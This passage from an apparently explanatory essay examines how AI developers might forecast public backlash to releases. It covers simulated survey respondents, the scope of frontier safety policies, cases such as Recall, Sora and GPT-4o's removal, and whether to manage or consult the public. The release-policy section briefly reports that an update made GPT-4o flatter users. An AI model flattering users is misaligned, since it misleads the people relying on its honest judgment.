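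Besides getting percentages wrong, simulated respondents can give unrealistic combinations of answers. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) tested for this and found that no model matched the variety of real respondents. Under the main settings, every model did worse than a crude method that drew each answer separately, as if a person's opinions on different questions were unrelated. A developer would therefore struggle to use such a sample to find people who love a product and would also be furious to lose it.

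There is some evidence on the other side. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku (2026) gave three language models each person's answers to some questions from a 2024 Taiwanese election survey and had the models predict that person's answers to others. The predictions were right 52% of the time, within six percentage points of a conventional statistical model trained on data from the same population. But accuracy ranged from 67% on party attitudes to 23% on sovereignty, one of Taiwan's most sensitive subjects.

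Describing each simulated person in more detail doesn't necessarily help either. Researchers at Prolific, another company that recruits survey participants, compared simulations with 996 Americans. Giving the model a demographic profile for each respondent tripled the error compared with asking it how the whole population would answer, according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*. The researchers recommend simulation only for exploratory work. A developer could, for example, use a model to draft hostile descriptions of a product and then test them on people.

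### What release policies cover

The best-known policies on when to release a model do not deal with public reaction. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set similar thresholds for dangers such as help with biological weapons.

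Leaving expected public anger out of a safety threshold is defensible. The public barely reacted to ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI treated as a high biological risk, so a rule that gave weight to expected anger would have made that release look safer than it was. But leaving it out also means that these policies did not cover Recall's default setting, Sora's opt-out rule or the removal of GPT-4o.

Some company policies partly address the risk of a backlash. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, published in 2022, requires teams to assess whom a system may affect and how it could harm them. Recall presumably went through such an assessment before Microsoft announced it in 2024, and it still drew a backlash. After an update made GPT-4o flatter users in the spring of 2025, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's personality as grounds to block a launch, and would let some users try models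 early. Three months later it removed GPT-4o without warning, and users objected. The new checks covered only how a model behaves, so they did not address reactions to its removal.

### Managing the reaction or consulting the public

Even a perfect forecast doesn't settle what the developer should do with it. One view is that a company should forecast a backlash in order to manage it. A company that expects trouble can give notice, ask for consent or change a default, all of which also benefit users. Forecasting can also keep it from shelving a useful product because it mistook a few loud critics for the public. If a hospital supplier shelves a cancer-scanning tool for fear of headlines, patients whose cancer the tool would have caught are worse off.

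The danger is that the company changes only its description of the feature. After reviewing experiments on wording, Slovic and colleagues concluded that people who run information campaigns have considerable ability to manipulate what others perceive. It isn't always easy to say when rewording is wrong. The changes Siminoff later suggested for Ring's advertisement would have made it both more soothing and more accurate.

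Reassurance can also backfire. An engineer who lists the unlikely ways buried nuclear waste could escape may leave the audience thinking they had never realised so much could go wrong. In the 1970s, leading researchers on recombinant DNA won praise for warning of its hypothetical risks, but soon regretted doing so as the public imagined worse and worse scenarios. A company could decide to keep quiet about risks for this reason, but OpenAI's published warning about ChatGPT agent caused no such alarm.

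The other view is that developers should consult the public because its objections may be right. Recall's critics were right about its security. Slovic's team argued more generally in 1980 that experts had made serious mistakes, such as irradiating enlarged tonsils and letting people watch atomic tests at close range. The team added that laypeople judge some things well and that most hazards can't be managed without the public's cooperation.

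The two views differ most when a backlash is unlikely. A company that only wants to manage reactions would see no need to act on a 1% chance of a backlash. But people can have good reasons to object and no way to cause a backlash. For instance, a welfare claimant whom an AI system wrongly rejects may not know that AI was involved, and is unlikely to start a protest that harms the developer.

Consultation is slow, the people who take part may not be typical, and a majority could block something that a minority badly needs. People are also poor judges of products they haven't used. Few of those who signed up for ChatGPT in its first week could have told a panel a year earlier that they wanted it.

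These objections are strongest for products that affect only the people who choose them, since users can try the product, easily opt out, and decide for themselves. They are much weaker when the harm falls on people who never chose the product, such as artists whose characters appear in Sora, people walking past a neighbour's camera, or families living beside a planned data centre. These people can't opt out of a trial release, so asking them first is the only way to take their concerns into account before the harm is done.

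In 2023 Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans help write the principles for an experimental chatbot, and in 2025 OpenAI changed some of its rules for model behaviour after comparing them with the views of more than 1,000 people around the world. Both companies consulted people about how a model should behave, but not about whether to release it. That fits the UCL survey, in which AI researchers preferred to involve the public downstream.

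A company that wants to consult people about a release, and not just prepare them for it, could write down in advance which answers would make it change or cancel the release, and publish that list with the results. If no answer would change its plans, the company is doing market research, which can still be worth doing, but it should tell the participants.
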